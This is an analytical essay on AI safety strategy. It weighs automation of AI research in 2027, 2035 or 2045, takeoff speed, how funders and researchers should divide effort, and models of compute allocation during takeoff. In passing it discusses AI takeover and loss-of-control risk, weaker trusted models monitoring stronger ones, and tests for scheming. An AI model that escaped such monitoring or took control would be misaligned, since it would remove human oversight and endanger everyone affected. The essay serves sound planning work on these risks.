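If AI research is automated in 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely do it first, and takeoff will probably be fast and driven by software. Governments and most industries will still use little AI, and the safety community will have plenty of money but no time to spend most of it. If automation comes in 2035, China has a substantial chance of leading, and society will have had a decade to get used to AI at today's level or above. If it comes in 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Takeoff will probably be slower still, and people might be able to use a lot of human-level AI labour during it.

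The expectation that later automation brings slower takeoff affects most of the note's conclusions. Models of AI progress give some support to one reason for this expectation, which is that if each step of progress is hard, AI arrives late and then improves slowly. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) includes a parameter for how much harder software improvements become as software gets better. Raising it delays automation more than almost any other change to the model. The model doesn't forecast takeoff, but a higher value would also slow software progress after automation. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) similarly found that if training AGI takes less computing power than its author expected, AGI comes sooner and takeoff is significantly faster.

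AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measured the connection in simulations. In 17 per cent of all runs, better research judgement alone would make each doubling of AI's contribution to research take less than about 70 per cent as long as the one before. The share was 35 per cent among runs in which AI outperformed the best human programmers by 2027. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because it partly reflects the model's assumption that AI systems which improve quickly at coding also tend to improve quickly at research judgement.

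The opposite view is based on compute overhang, a stock of chips so large that developers could scale up a new method immediately. Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that early AGI would probably bring a slower takeoff because the overhang would be smaller. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that the supply of computing power could jump later, through better chip technology or a sudden inflow of capital. Regulation could have the same effect, since a ban on large training runs would let unused computing power build up until the ban ended.

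Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers at AI Futures Project, doubts his own model on this point. He thinks takeoff might be extremely fast if AGI comes late, because a lot of computing power would have accumulated by then and the first working methods would probably waste much of it, leaving room for quick improvement.

Which view is right probably depends on why automation came late. If the only reason was that research was hard, takeoff should be slow too. If a pause held back training while factories kept making chips, or if the field was waiting for one missing idea, takeoff could be fast. This uncertainty is a particular problem for the 2045 scenario. In METR's note, Thomas Kwa thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. He defines a wall as growth in computing power and staff slowing around 2030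 with nobody finding a better method. Slower growth in computing power would limit the overhang, but a deliberate pause might not. Forethought's assumption is therefore safer for comparing 2027 with 2035 than for drawing conclusions about 2045.

### Two ways to improve the future

Forethought divides the good that people can do into raising *P*, the probability of avoiding an AI takeover, and raising *K*, the value of the future if they avoid one. *K* is on a scale where 0 is the future after a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future.

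- Takeover impact is the increase in *P* multiplied by *K*.
- Trajectory impact is *P* multiplied by the increase in *K*.

Work that raises both *P* and *K* adds (*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀) to the expected value of the future, where the subscript 0 marks values without the work and 1 marks values with it. If *P* is 0.80 and *K* is 0.25, work that raises *P* by one percentage point adds 0.0025, and work that raises *K* by 0.01 adds 0.008.

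Alignment research mainly raises *P*, while preventing AI-enabled coups or improving public debate mainly raises *K*. People who argue for concentrating on early automation usually ask only how far they could raise *P*. But in the formula, the value of raising *P* also depends on *K*, because a world that avoids takeover and then falls under a small dictatorship has gained much less than one that goes on to do well. If *K* is lower when automation comes early, the same reduction in takeover risk is worth less in that case.

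### What the future would be worth

To compare *K* across the three dates, Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible. Such a future has to pass four tests. They estimate the probability of passing each one, given that people have avoided takeover and passed the earlier tests, and multiply the four probabilities to get *K*.

| Probability of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
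|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or compromise | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| *K*, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
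| *K*, recalculated from the factors | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than twenty people control nearly all the world's resources. The other catastrophes are mainly war and biological weapons. Values are good enough if the people who hold them would reach a near-best future given time to think carefully. Failures of reflection or compromise include fixing values permanently too soon and failing to strike bargains between groups that want different things.

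Taylor's factors for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, but her published figure is 0.14. Perhaps she revised a factor without updating the product. The future is worth 93 per cent more if automation comes in 2035 than in 2045 on the published figures, and 75 per cent more on the recalculated ones. The order of the three dates doesn't change. The small difference in MacAskill's 2045 figure is probably due to rounding.

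MacAskill's estimates are far lower than Taylor's, mostly because he gives some weight to a strict view of which values are good enough. But the choice between dates depends only on the ratio between each person's estimates for those dates, so this gap matters little. In the published figures, the 2035 estimate is 1.29 times the 2027 estimate for Taylor and 1.54 times for MacAskill, which is where Forethought's "about 30-50%" comes from. A researcher would need to cut takeover risk by about 1.3 percentage points in the 2027 world on Taylor's figures, or about 1.5 on MacAskill's, to do as much good as a 1-point cut in the 2035 world.

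The ratios depend mostly on the factors that Taylor and MacAskill trust least. On the first two rows alone, the 2035 future is only 4 per cent better than the 2027 one for Taylor and 6 per cent better for MacAskill. The rest of the advantage comes from the rows on values and reflection. Taylor calls her numbers for both illegible guesses, and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection. The note names extreme concentration of power as the main reason early automation is worse, but that row contributes only 5 to 8 per cent. Concentration also lowers the row on values, since a world run by a hundred people passes the first test but may still have nobody in charge with good enough values.

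Taylor and MacAskill acknowledge how fragile this result is. They had expected the future to look best if automation came latest, and they changed their minds while filling in the table. They say a slightly different model, or estimates made on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They consider the method more important than the numbers.

### Researchers, funders and other work

In their note, Taylor and MacAskill quantify the extra risk reduction that early work must achieve, but they rely on judgement for how much it does achieve. They find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the subject and can start at once achieve enough. These people should concentrate on early automation.

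A simple calculation supports them. Under logarithmic returns, if eight more years double the total work on a risk, a researcher achieves twice as much in the 2027 world as in one where automation comes eight years later, which is more than the required factor of 1.3 or 1.5. But this holds only if the research can be useful by the end of 2027, which rules out a method that takes four years to develop.

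Forethought reaches a different conclusion for funders, who it thinks should focus on scenarios closer to 2035. In the 2027 scenario, people are scarcer than money, and a donor would struggle to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars before takeoff. With more time, organisations can grow and train staff. A slower takeoff might also let donors pay for AI systems to do research, and unlike a human researcher, an AI system that does a job well can be copied thousands of times.

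For work that raises *K*, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend planning for 2045. They are unsure whether people could raise *K* more or less by then, but they think takeover would be less likely, so more of the improvement would survive. Society would know more and would have spent more on safety. A slower takeoff would also help, because many safety plans use weaker, trusted models to watch stronger ones, which fails if each model is far more capable than the last. However, they acknowledge that today's models learn human values from human writing, and whatever replaces them might be harder to align.

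The advantage of late automation for this kind of work is limited, though, because *P* can't exceed 1. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 90 per cent with early automation, even perfect safety later would make the same improvement in *K* worth only 11 per cent more. If that chance is 50 per cent, the improvement could be worth at most twice as much. The recommendation is therefore strong only for people who think early automation would be very dangerous, and a modest loss of influence by 2045 could cancel the advantage for everyone else.

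### China, growth and influence

China affects the estimate more than any other country. In the three worlds, Taylor puts its chance of gaining a decisive advantage over all rivals at 10, 30 and 50 per cent, and she thinks such an advantage would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time. For the United States, she puts the chance of a decisive advantage at 85, 55 and 35 per cent, and the risk that a coup follows at 22, 10 and 7 per cent.

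If China's chance instead stayed at 10 per cent throughout and no other country took its place, the first row would rise to about 90 per cent for 2035 and 93 per cent for 2045. The 2035 future would be worth 46 per cent more than the 2027 one, compared with 31 per cent on Taylor's own factors. *K* for 2045 would rise from 0.157 to 0.19, still below its 2027 value. But the rows on values and reflection also depend partly on China and would probably rise too. Doubts about China's rise therefore strengthen the case for later dates.

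AI Futures Project's 2026 update puts the best Chinese models about seven months behind the American ones and considers 12 per cent a reasonable guess at China's share of computing power. It also reports no sign that the Chinese government has merged its companies' AI projects, though the forecasters say they aren't experts on China. This current evidence is consistent with an American lead in 2027, but it is little help in predicting who will lead in 2035, when China might make its own advanced chips.

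Kokotajlo (2020), in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, argued that the longer AI took to arrive, the more likely Asia was to build it first. A commenter replied that China had only four times America's population and produced far fewer breakthroughs. Kokotajlo mostly agreed about innovation, but expected AI development to become more like building a dam than inventing something new, and thought American ideas would reach China in less than a year. A gap of seven months fits that guess. China's industrial strength will count for more as time passes if computing power matters most, and for less if new ideas do.

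The case for planning for early AI depends heavily on whether early or late AI would bring a faster takeoff. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo favoured planning for early AI partly because he expected late AI to bring a fast takeoff, with few early failures to warn people. Taylor and MacAskill expect late AI to bring a slow takeoff. All three agree that a slow takeoff gives people more chance to act, but they expect it at different dates.

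Funders most often justify waiting by pointing to growth in resources. Forethought assumes that the community's people and money might keep growing by 10 to 25 per cent a year, roughly the rate of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good. Over eight years, that would multiply resources by between 2 and 6. Recent growth has been much faster. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its giving across all causes rose by more than half in 2025. The rough tally of AI safety money more than tripled in 2026.

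But growth in total spending makes each later dollar less valuable. A dollar invested at 10 per cent a year becomes $2.14 by 2035. Under logarithmic returns, and after allowing for the more valuable future, that $2.14 does more good than a dollar spent on the 2027 scenario only if total resources by 2035 are less than about three times the total by 2027. Even if annual spending stopped growing in 2026, total spending over the ten years to 2035 would be five times that over the two years to 2027. So growth alone doesn't favour the later date. The case for funders to wait depends on how little they could usefully spend by 2027.

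That limit isn't absolute. Coefficient Giving is short of grantmakers, yet it gave Resolution most of its grant up front. Early grants can also help no matter when automation comes. *When you donate can matter more than where*, a 2026 forum post, looks at Timaeus, one of the groups that became Resolution. Timaeus raised about $600,000 in 2023. If it deserves a fifth of the credit for Resolution's $160 million grant, the early donors' money brought in about 53 times as much. However, the post picks a successful example and measures money raised rather than risk reduced.

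The assumption that most clearly favours early automation is that the safety community has influence over AI companies. Many of its members work for or with today's leading developers, so a new safety method has a good chance of reaching someone who could use it. Forethought expects this influence to weaken if governments take over AI projects, new companies overtake the old ones or the lead passes to China. The leaders can change quickly. In 2020, Kokotajlo estimated that if transformative AI came within seven years, OpenAI had a 40 per cent chance of building it, DeepMind 20 per cent and everyone else 40 per cent. Anthropic did not yet exist. Former OpenAI staff founded it the next year and many safety researchers joined, so in that case the community kept its influence when the leaders changed.

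Access also doesn't guarantee influence. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, but the company still decided how much of the most informative evidence the public could see. Lawrence Chan complained that companies had weakened their commitments, and these were the companies where the community had the best connections. Safety staff probably have more influence over a company's technical methods than over whether it slows down, so access helps more with oversight and alignment than with plans that need a company to stop.

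### How much weight early automation deserved

The planner of early 2025 who gave a 30 per cent chance to full automation by 2030 would, on probability alone, give that case 30 per cent of the effort on takeover risk. If such work has three times the leverage when automation comes early, the share rises to 56 per cent. Allowing for the lower value of the future in that case reduces it to 50 per cent on Taylor's factors and 45 per cent on MacAskill's. This is only a rough check, because the sources used somewhat different dates, but it suggests that leverage justified giving early automation nearly half the effort on takeover risk, though not ignoring later dates.

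For a planner who now puts the chance of early automation at 60 per cent, the same calculation gives 74 to 78 per cent, most of which comes from that probability. Leverage mattered more to the decision in 2024 and 2025, when many people still thought early automation was unlikely, and the figures for leverage were mostly guesses.

An early date also makes some work on misuse more urgent. If AI could automate research by 2030, models that can find flaws in hospital software will probably arrive before then, and few defenders will have had time to prepare. A funder who accepts the argument about leverage should therefore compare urgent work on automated research with urgent work on misuse, not with misuse work that could wait until 2040.

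Within automated research, the argument favours work that experienced people can finish soon and companies could adopt quickly, such as better monitoring of AI agents or tests for scheming. It gives less support to plans for an intelligence explosion lasting months, because those also depend on takeoff being fast, and the link between early automation and fast takeoff is still disputed. Most work on structural risk aims to raise *K*, so by Forethought's own reasoning it has the most leverage if automation comes late. Researchers who moved from that work to prepare for 2027 may therefore have left the work where their skills would achieve most.

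## Dividing effort between fast and slow takeoff

A planner who can't tell whether takeoff will be fast or slow can bet, by putting nearly all effort into work that helps in one case, or hedge, by spreading effort so that the result is tolerable in both. Hedging gives a worse result in the more likely case than betting on it would. In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord compares the choice to that of a town near a volcano. Some experts expect an eruption within a year, and others expect one in ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if the town only plans an evacuation and the volcano stays quiet for ten years, it will have missed the chance to build the earthworks.

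Hedging between AI scenarios can improve the expected result as well as the worst one, because returns diminish. If 90 per cent of the money already goes to one scenario, the next dollar may do more good in the other, even if the other is less likely. A planner therefore doesn't need to be unusually cautious to favour hedging. Home insurance is different, because a household usually pays more in premiums, on average, than it gets back.

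### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026, is about when AI will arrive, not how fast it will improve afterwards. Informed people disagree widely about the date, and Ord thinks nobody has good reason to be confident that their own camp is right. He concludes that everyone should spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates. His own median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years away. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress.

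Even forecasters known for predicting early dates give wide distributions. Daniel Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but he gives only a 27 per cent chance of it arriving by then. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term and gets 28 per cent for the current term, 35 per cent for the next, 13 per cent for the one after and 24 per cent for later ones. On this forecast, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65 per cent chance of being wrong.

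Ord applies this to his own work. He used to think it was too late to write another book, since a book takes about five years from the first plan to any real effect. But he sees only a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. If AI arriving first would make the book useless, and its value is otherwise unaffected, the book keeps 80 per cent of its expected value. Someone's best project is often several times better than their second best, so a 20 per cent loss will often leave it the best.

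Much other work also takes years to produce results. Ord lists founding a research field, an organisation or a movement, doing foundational research, completing a PhD, changing career, rising through a government or large organisation, and training promising students. In 2009 he and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities and has since attracted more than 10,000 members. When Allan Dafoe first told Ord about AI governance ten years ago, Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

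Ord picked these examples after they had succeeded, and many new organisations and fields never grow like this. His more modest general guess is that if someone's best option ignoring AI would take five to ten years to pay off, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI's arrival.

Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little against early arrival. He thinks people who work on AI risk hedge strongly against it, and he worries that they may have started betting on it. He isn't sure, because nobody can easily see the field's whole portfolio, and the available figures on grants and staff don't settle the question. In the interview he says governments are making the bigger mistake.

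Ord wants people to specialise so that somebody covers each plausible period and individuals don't all have to hedge. He thinks someone well placed to achieve something now should carry on, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't give it up. Coefficient Giving's arrangement looks similar, with one team for early arrival and others that allow for a range of dates.

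He also warns against choosing a plan in order to avoid regret, since a project that AI makes obsolete may still have been the right choice. By the same reasoning, preparing for an intelligence explosion that never comes can be the right choice if the odds and likely benefits justified the work.

### Early work that stays useful later

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with much of the essay, including the wide range of dates, but thought most people in the field should still concentrate on early arrival. He weighted people by the quality of their work, so he meant most of the field's talent and not necessarily most of its members. He gave three main reasons:

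- Work on early scenarios has more leverage. His reasons overlap with Delaney's, but he adds that people think more clearly about events that are close.
- Early scenarios are likely enough. He put the chance of full automation of AI research at perhaps 25 per cent within two and a half years and 50 per cent within five.
- Work aimed at early scenarios transfers fairly well to later ones and usually does little harm there, while work aimed at late scenarios is less useful if AI comes early.

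With Greenblatt's probabilities, the book in Ord's calculation keeps 50 per cent of its expected value instead of 80 per cent, assuming full automation would make it useless. To match a project with immediate benefits, it would have to be twice as good, rather than 1.25 times as good. An unusually good slow project could still meet that requirement. In the interview, Ord accepts that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value, but says this matters little if it would otherwise do ten or a hundred times as much good.

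A long project's value also depends on takeoff speed. If automation arrives in the fourth year of a five-year project and takeoff then lasts ten years, the project can finish in time to be useful. If only a fast takeoff would make the project worthless, a 50 per cent chance of automation within five years and a 40 per cent chance that a fast takeoff follows would reduce its expected value by 20 per cent, the same as on Ord's forecast. A slow takeoff would probably reduce its value somewhat too, so the true loss is larger. But someone who expects automation soon and doubts that takeoff will be fast has almost as much reason as Ord to start slow work.

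The claim about leverage is disputable. Forethought estimates that the future is worth more if automation comes later, which would reduce the advantage of early work. Greenblatt himself has some sympathy for the view that much of the effort should go to improving the future in ways other than avoiding takeover, and that this work achieves more if AI comes late. He currently rejects both parts of that view but is very unsure.

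Of Greenblatt's reasons, transfer matters most for deciding how to hedge, because work that helps in every case is itself a hedge. A method that researchers design for monitoring AI agents in 2028 will probably still help a company in 2036, while a student who starts a PhD in 2026 won't have finished it by 2028. But automated researchers could continue an unfinished research programme. Ord also points out that transformers, the design behind today's language models, didn't exist nine years ago, so a method that relies on the details of current models may be useless by 2035.

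Some early work could also do harm if AI comes late. One reader told Greenblatt that AI companies justify advancing the technology by saying that it is coming soon anyway and that they will handle it responsibly. Ord worries that if the field keeps warning that the world is about to change and years pass without it happening, people may stop listening before the danger arrives.

Greenblatt argues that work done for early dates carries over to later ones, mostly within the same problem. But the critics want effort moved from one risk to another. A better monitor for AI research agents may be as useful in 2036 as in 2028 and still do nothing to stop an engineered pandemic.

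### Gaining time

Dickens (2025), in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, had argued against the usual recommendation of more research on problems such as misuse, mass unemployment and the gradual loss of human influence, because the research won't be finished if AI comes soon. In reply to Ord, he argued that the field does too much alignment research and too little to delay powerful AI. The sooner AI comes, the less likely anyone is to solve alignment in time, and he thinks that if it comes soon, the best answer to the other problems is to pause AI development. By this argument, the field hedges badly against early arrival even if it devotes much of its effort to that scenario.

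A delay would be worth most to people who expect AI soonest. If it moved every date in Greenblatt's forecast back by two and a half years, the chance that automation overtakes a five-year project would fall from 50 to 25 per cent, and the project's expected value would rise by half. On Ord's forecast, a two-year delay would cut the chance from 20 to about 10 per cent and raise the project's expected value by only an eighth. The extra time would also help people working on other risks, such as pandemics or the concentration of power.

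It is much less certain whether money can buy such a delay. The 2024 plan relied mainly on voluntary commitments, which companies later weakened. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence, but accepts that it could provoke a backlash or let unused computing power build up. The calculation shows that gaining time deserves a serious attempt, but deciding how large that attempt should be also requires an estimate of how much delay a given effort would produce.

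### Work that can wait and work that can't

Option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known, favours preparing for early scenarios. People who prepare for AI arriving by 2030 can still prepare for later dates if it hasn't arrived by then, but people who put off preparing for early AI may be too late. Cotton-Barratt argued in 2015 that the field might be underinvesting in early scenarios for this reason, even though he considered them relatively unlikely. The forum post *Timing of existential risk mitigation* adds that people foresee near risks more clearly than distant ones, so they can target their efforts better at near ones.

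An example with invented figures shows how strong the argument can be. Suppose AI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving early, returns to spending are logarithmic, and work on either case matters equally if that case happens. A field will spend $100 million before the early date and another $900 million, all on the late case, before the late date. If it splits the first $100 million equally, the early case gets $50 million and the late case eventually gets $950 million. Giving the whole $100 million to the early case doubles that case's total, a gain of 0.2 × ln 2, or about 0.14. The late case's total falls to $900 million, a loss of 0.8 × ln(950/900), or about 0.04. The gain from concentrating on the unlikely case first is therefore over three times the loss.

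The result depends on later money being able to replace earlier money. Some work has to be done in sequence, such as training students who then train others, or negotiating a treaty and then building the institution that enforces it. Ord called this property "serial depth" in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. Suppose it means that only a tenth of the later $900 million can make up for a late start. Moving the first $50 million then cuts the useful total for late work from $140 million to $90 million. The loss is 0.8 × ln(140/90), or about 0.35, and the move does more harm than good.

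Option value is therefore a weaker reason to postpone work that takes a long time. Engineers can patch hospital software in 2030 with tools that don't exist yet, but a new vaccine factory can take years to build, and new norms for sharing power between governments and AI companies could take decades. Structural risk probably has the most work of this kind, so people who left it in 2024, assuming they could return later, may have lost more than they expected.

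### A model with two worlds

A small model can show how probability and value combine. Takeoff is fast with probability *p* and slow with probability 1 − *p*. Work on automated research helps only if takeoff is fast, and other work helps only if it is slow. If a share *s* of the budget goes to automated research and returns are logarithmic, the expected good is

*A*·ln(*s*) + *B*·ln(1 − *s*)

Here *A* is *p* times the value of work on automated research in a fast takeoff, and *B* is (1 − *p*) times the value of other work in a slow one. The budget is best divided when the next dollar does equal good on either side, so *A*/*s* = *B*/(1 − *s*). The best share is therefore *s* = *A*/(*A* + *B*).

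The table gives the best share of effort for automated research when that work is worth 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 times as much as other work, with each valued in its own case. The last column gives the ratio of values that would justify a share of 80 per cent.

| *p* | Half as valuable | Equally valuable | Twice as valuable | Three times as valuable | Ratio needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 25% | 36 |
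| 24% | 14% | 24% | 39% | 49% | 12.7 |
| 33% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 60% | 8 |
| 40% | 25% | 40% | 57% | 67% | 6 |
| 60% | 43% | 60% | 75% | 82% | 2.7 |

The probabilities of 10 and 24 per cent are the illustrative planner's estimates, in early 2025 and now, of the chance that AI research is fully automated by 2030 and a fast takeoff follows. The other three probabilities are possible values for the chance of a fast takeoff once AI research is fully automated. The ratios of value are invented, since nobody has published an estimate. They have to reflect both how much harm each risk could do and how far money can reduce it.

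If the two kinds of work are equally valuable, the best share for automated research is *p*, the chance of a fast takeoff. A planner in 2025 who put that chance at one in three could justify spending half the budget on automated research by judging that work twice as valuable as the other kind. To justify spending 80 per cent, the planner would have to judge it eight times as valuable. Some people believe it is, because they think a fast takeoff could end in human extinction and that slow harms are mostly recoverable. But they would need to defend the factor of eight separately from their estimate of *p*.

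For a given ratio of values, the expected good is linear in *p*, so only the average of *p* matters. A planner equally torn between estimates of 10 and 70 per cent should divide the budget as if *p* were 40 per cent. The planner doesn't have to decide which estimate is right, or wait for the two camps to agree, before spending. This supports Ord's advice to plan with a wide distribution, although he applies it to dates.

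### The cost of getting the share wrong

If *A* and *B* add up to 1 and the best share is *s*\*, spending a share *s* instead loses

*s*\*·ln(*s*\*/*s*) + (1 − *s*\*)·ln((1 − *s*\*)/(1 − *s*))

in log units. A loss in log units can be turned into wasted money, because shrinking the whole budget while keeping the best division would have the same effect. The table does this for a best share of 50 per cent.

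| Share spent on automated research | Loss in log units | Equivalent waste of the whole budget |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.02 | 2% |
| 70% | 0.09 | 8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 20% |
| 90% | 0.51 | 40% |
| 95% | 0.83 | 56% |

Small errors in the split do little harm, but the harm rises steeply as one side's share approaches zero. Spending 80 per cent of the budget on one side when the best share was half is equivalent to wasting a fifth of the budget. The equivalent loss is two fifths if the best share was one third, but only about 5 per cent if it was two thirds.

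The real split isn't known, but grant totals give a rough idea. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants for 2026 and its projected biosecurity grants split 82 to 18. If only the three AI safety grants closest to automated research are counted, the split is 57 to 43. If half was the right share, the first split implies a serious error and the second a loss of about 1 per cent. The criticism therefore depends more on how much of the AI safety money relies on a fast takeoff than on small differences in *p*.

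### Outside spending and transfer

So far the model covers a single budget. If other people also spend money on these risks, the best split applies to everyone's combined spending. Suppose the safety community has 100 units of money, the best overall share for automated research is half, and others spend 60 units, all on the remaining risks. The total is 160, so 80 should go to automated research. The community should supply all 80 and spend its other 20 on the remaining risks. If others spend 100 units or more on the remaining risks, the community should put everything into automated research.

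The community's best contribution to automated research falls if companies pay for some of that work. If others spend 60 units on the remaining risks and AI companies spend 40 on overseeing their own research systems, total spending is 200 units, and the community should contribute 60 of its 100 units to automated research. The best contribution falls further if most outside spending doesn't address catastrophic cases. If only a tenth of the 60 units is relevant and companies spend nothing, it is 53. These amounts are invented, but they show that the case for heavy concentration depended on other people doing a lot of useful work on misuse and structural risk.

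Transfer between the two worlds matters as much. Let *t* be the fraction of its usual effect that work on automated research has in a slow takeoff, measured against a dollar of other work. Let *u* be the same fraction for other work in a fast takeoff. With no outside spending, the best share becomes

*s*\*/(1 − *t*) − (1 − *s*\*)·*u*/(1 − *u*)

where *s*\* is the best share without transfer. A result above 1 means that everything should go to automated research, and a result below 0 means that nothing should. The transfer rates in the table are invented too.

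| *t* | *u* | Best share if *s*\* is 50% | Best share if *s*\* is 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 25% | 0 | 67% | 44% |
| 50% | 0 | 100% | 67% |
| 0 | 25% | 33% | 11% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 22% |
| 50% | 25% | 83% | 44% |

If Greenblatt is right that early work transfers better, *t* is larger than *u*, and the best share can rise a lot. With *t* at 50 per cent and *u* at 25 per cent, an even split becomes 83 to 17. The table also shows that equal transfer in both directions can make the best division more lopsided. With *s*\* at one third and both rates at 25 per cent, the share falls from 33 to 22 per cent, because work meant for each world now partly protects the other, so the planner can put more effort into the more valuable side.

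The different kinds of work grouped under automated research don't all have the same transfer rate. Oversight of research systems probably has a high *t*, while planning for an explosion has a *t* close to zero. Work on misuse may have a high *u*, because people could still use AI to design a pathogen in a fast takeoff, and securing models against theft matters whether takeoff is fast or slow. Greenblatt's claim about dates therefore supports putting a lot of money into oversight, but it gives almost no support to spending the same amount on plans for an explosion, and it doesn't settle how to divide effort between risks.

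### Measures a company can use at any time

Google DeepMind's plan from April 2025 starts from much the same uncertainty as Ord's essay but divides the work differently. Shah and colleagues prefer measures that a company could adopt at short notice, which they call an "anytime" approach. They leave out foundational research that might take many years, although they think it could eventually make AI safer. They also postpone work on some risks, including most of those specific to superintelligence, until there is better evidence about the systems that would cause them.

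Postponing work on a risk relies on being able to return to it later, and a fast takeoff could leave too little time for that. Shah and colleagues respond by assuming that capability won't jump sharply without a large increase in inputs such as computing power and research effort, however little calendar time that increase takes. Warning signs should therefore still appear in order, even if only weeks apart. But this helps only if safety research speeds up as much as the rest of AI research. Shah and colleagues expect this for tasks both share, such as running experiments and building datasets, but find it hard to predict for other tasks.

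For one company this is a reasonable specialisation of the kind Ord recommends, since outsiders can't install safety measures in Google's training process. The measures should also work well whether AI arrives early or late, as long as developers keep building it in roughly the same way. Shah and colleagues say they would have to fundamentally rethink their approach if a different method took over, which becomes more likely the longer AI takes to arrive. If every organisation followed the same plan, nobody would do the slow research that could help in that case. Universities and independent funders are better placed to pay for that research, so a company's decision to leave it out is a reason for them to do more.

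### Dividing computing power during takeoff

A company will face a similar choice once takeoff has begun. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. In the model, takeoff runs from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts, and lasts 18 months at full speed. The company starts by giving 50 per cent of its computing power to capability research, 5 per cent to safety and 45 per cent to customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger.

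Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance that humans lose control of AI at full speed, a figure taken from an example by the AI Futures Project. Raising safety's share of computing power to about 15 per cent throughout, by taking it from customers, cuts the risk to 58 per cent. Taking the same amount from customers, but mostly at the start, cuts it to 51 per cent. In that plan, safety gets more than a third of the computing power at first, and its share falls back to 5 per cent about halfway through the rise in capability. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead, the same approach cuts it to 14 per cent. These results follow from the assumptions and aren't forecasts.

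Safety work does more when it is done early, because the knowledge it produces protects against all the danger still to come. Customers also lose less from early work, because the company has less computing power and weaker models at that point. The baseline assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does, which strengthens the case for early work, but Gan finds that the pattern holds even if some danger continues.

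The company can also take computing power from capability research. That slows progress and gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it prolongs exposure to each dangerous stage and delays better service for customers. In the baseline, taking computing power from customers is better if they can use all the computing power that capability research frees when takeoff ends. Taking it from capability research becomes better if research uses more than about 64 per cent of the total. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. If all of that was research, Anthropic should slow capability research, but the figure includes free users and internal use, so research's share might be below 64 per cent.

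Gan found that changing the length of takeoff from 9 to 36 months doesn't change which source is cheaper, so within that range a company could settle that question without knowing how fast takeoff will be. A company could also fix its shares before knowing how well safety research works. Gan tested 13 possibilities, and in the ten where safety research doesn't also make AI more capable, the chosen fixed rule came within 0.28 percentage points of the best choice on the same grid of options. When safety research does advance capability, the gap is much larger, at 5.9 points in one of the main cases. Like the two-world model, this suggests that a planner can tolerate a moderate error about the details, but it is worth finding out early which safety research also speeds up AI.

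Gan's model assumes the danger is misaligned AI, so it can't be used to divide effort between automated research and misuse or structural risk. It does give a reason to prepare for a fast takeoff. A company can move a third of its computing power to safety in a day, but that will achieve little unless researchers already have experiments worth running and ways to check the results. Some of that preparation has to happen before anyone knows how fast takeoff will be. It costs far less than the computing power, so a planner who thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely could still fund it without giving up much elsewhere.

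## Whether automated research multiplies every other risk

Many defenders of the focus on automated research think such research makes nearly every other danger from AI worse, so that work on it is also work on engineered pandemics, coups and war. They therefore reject the idea that automated research and other risks compete for the same money. If they are right, a critic who wants to move money from work on automated research to work on misuse is moving it from a cause to one of its effects.

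In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call automated research a "risk catalyst" and suggest that it could make other risks more severe. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a broader version, in which AI capabilities could advance too fast for society to keep up, people could lose control of superhuman systems, and checks on power could erode. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites a survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated research as a serious or primary risk. That ranking doesn't show how much automated research multiplies other risks, which nobody has measured.

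### Faster invention of weapons

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse write that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI systems can replace human researchers and their total output rivals humanity's, companies can set them to work on other sciences as well as AI. The paper predicts that this will produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, and some of that progress would be in weapons.

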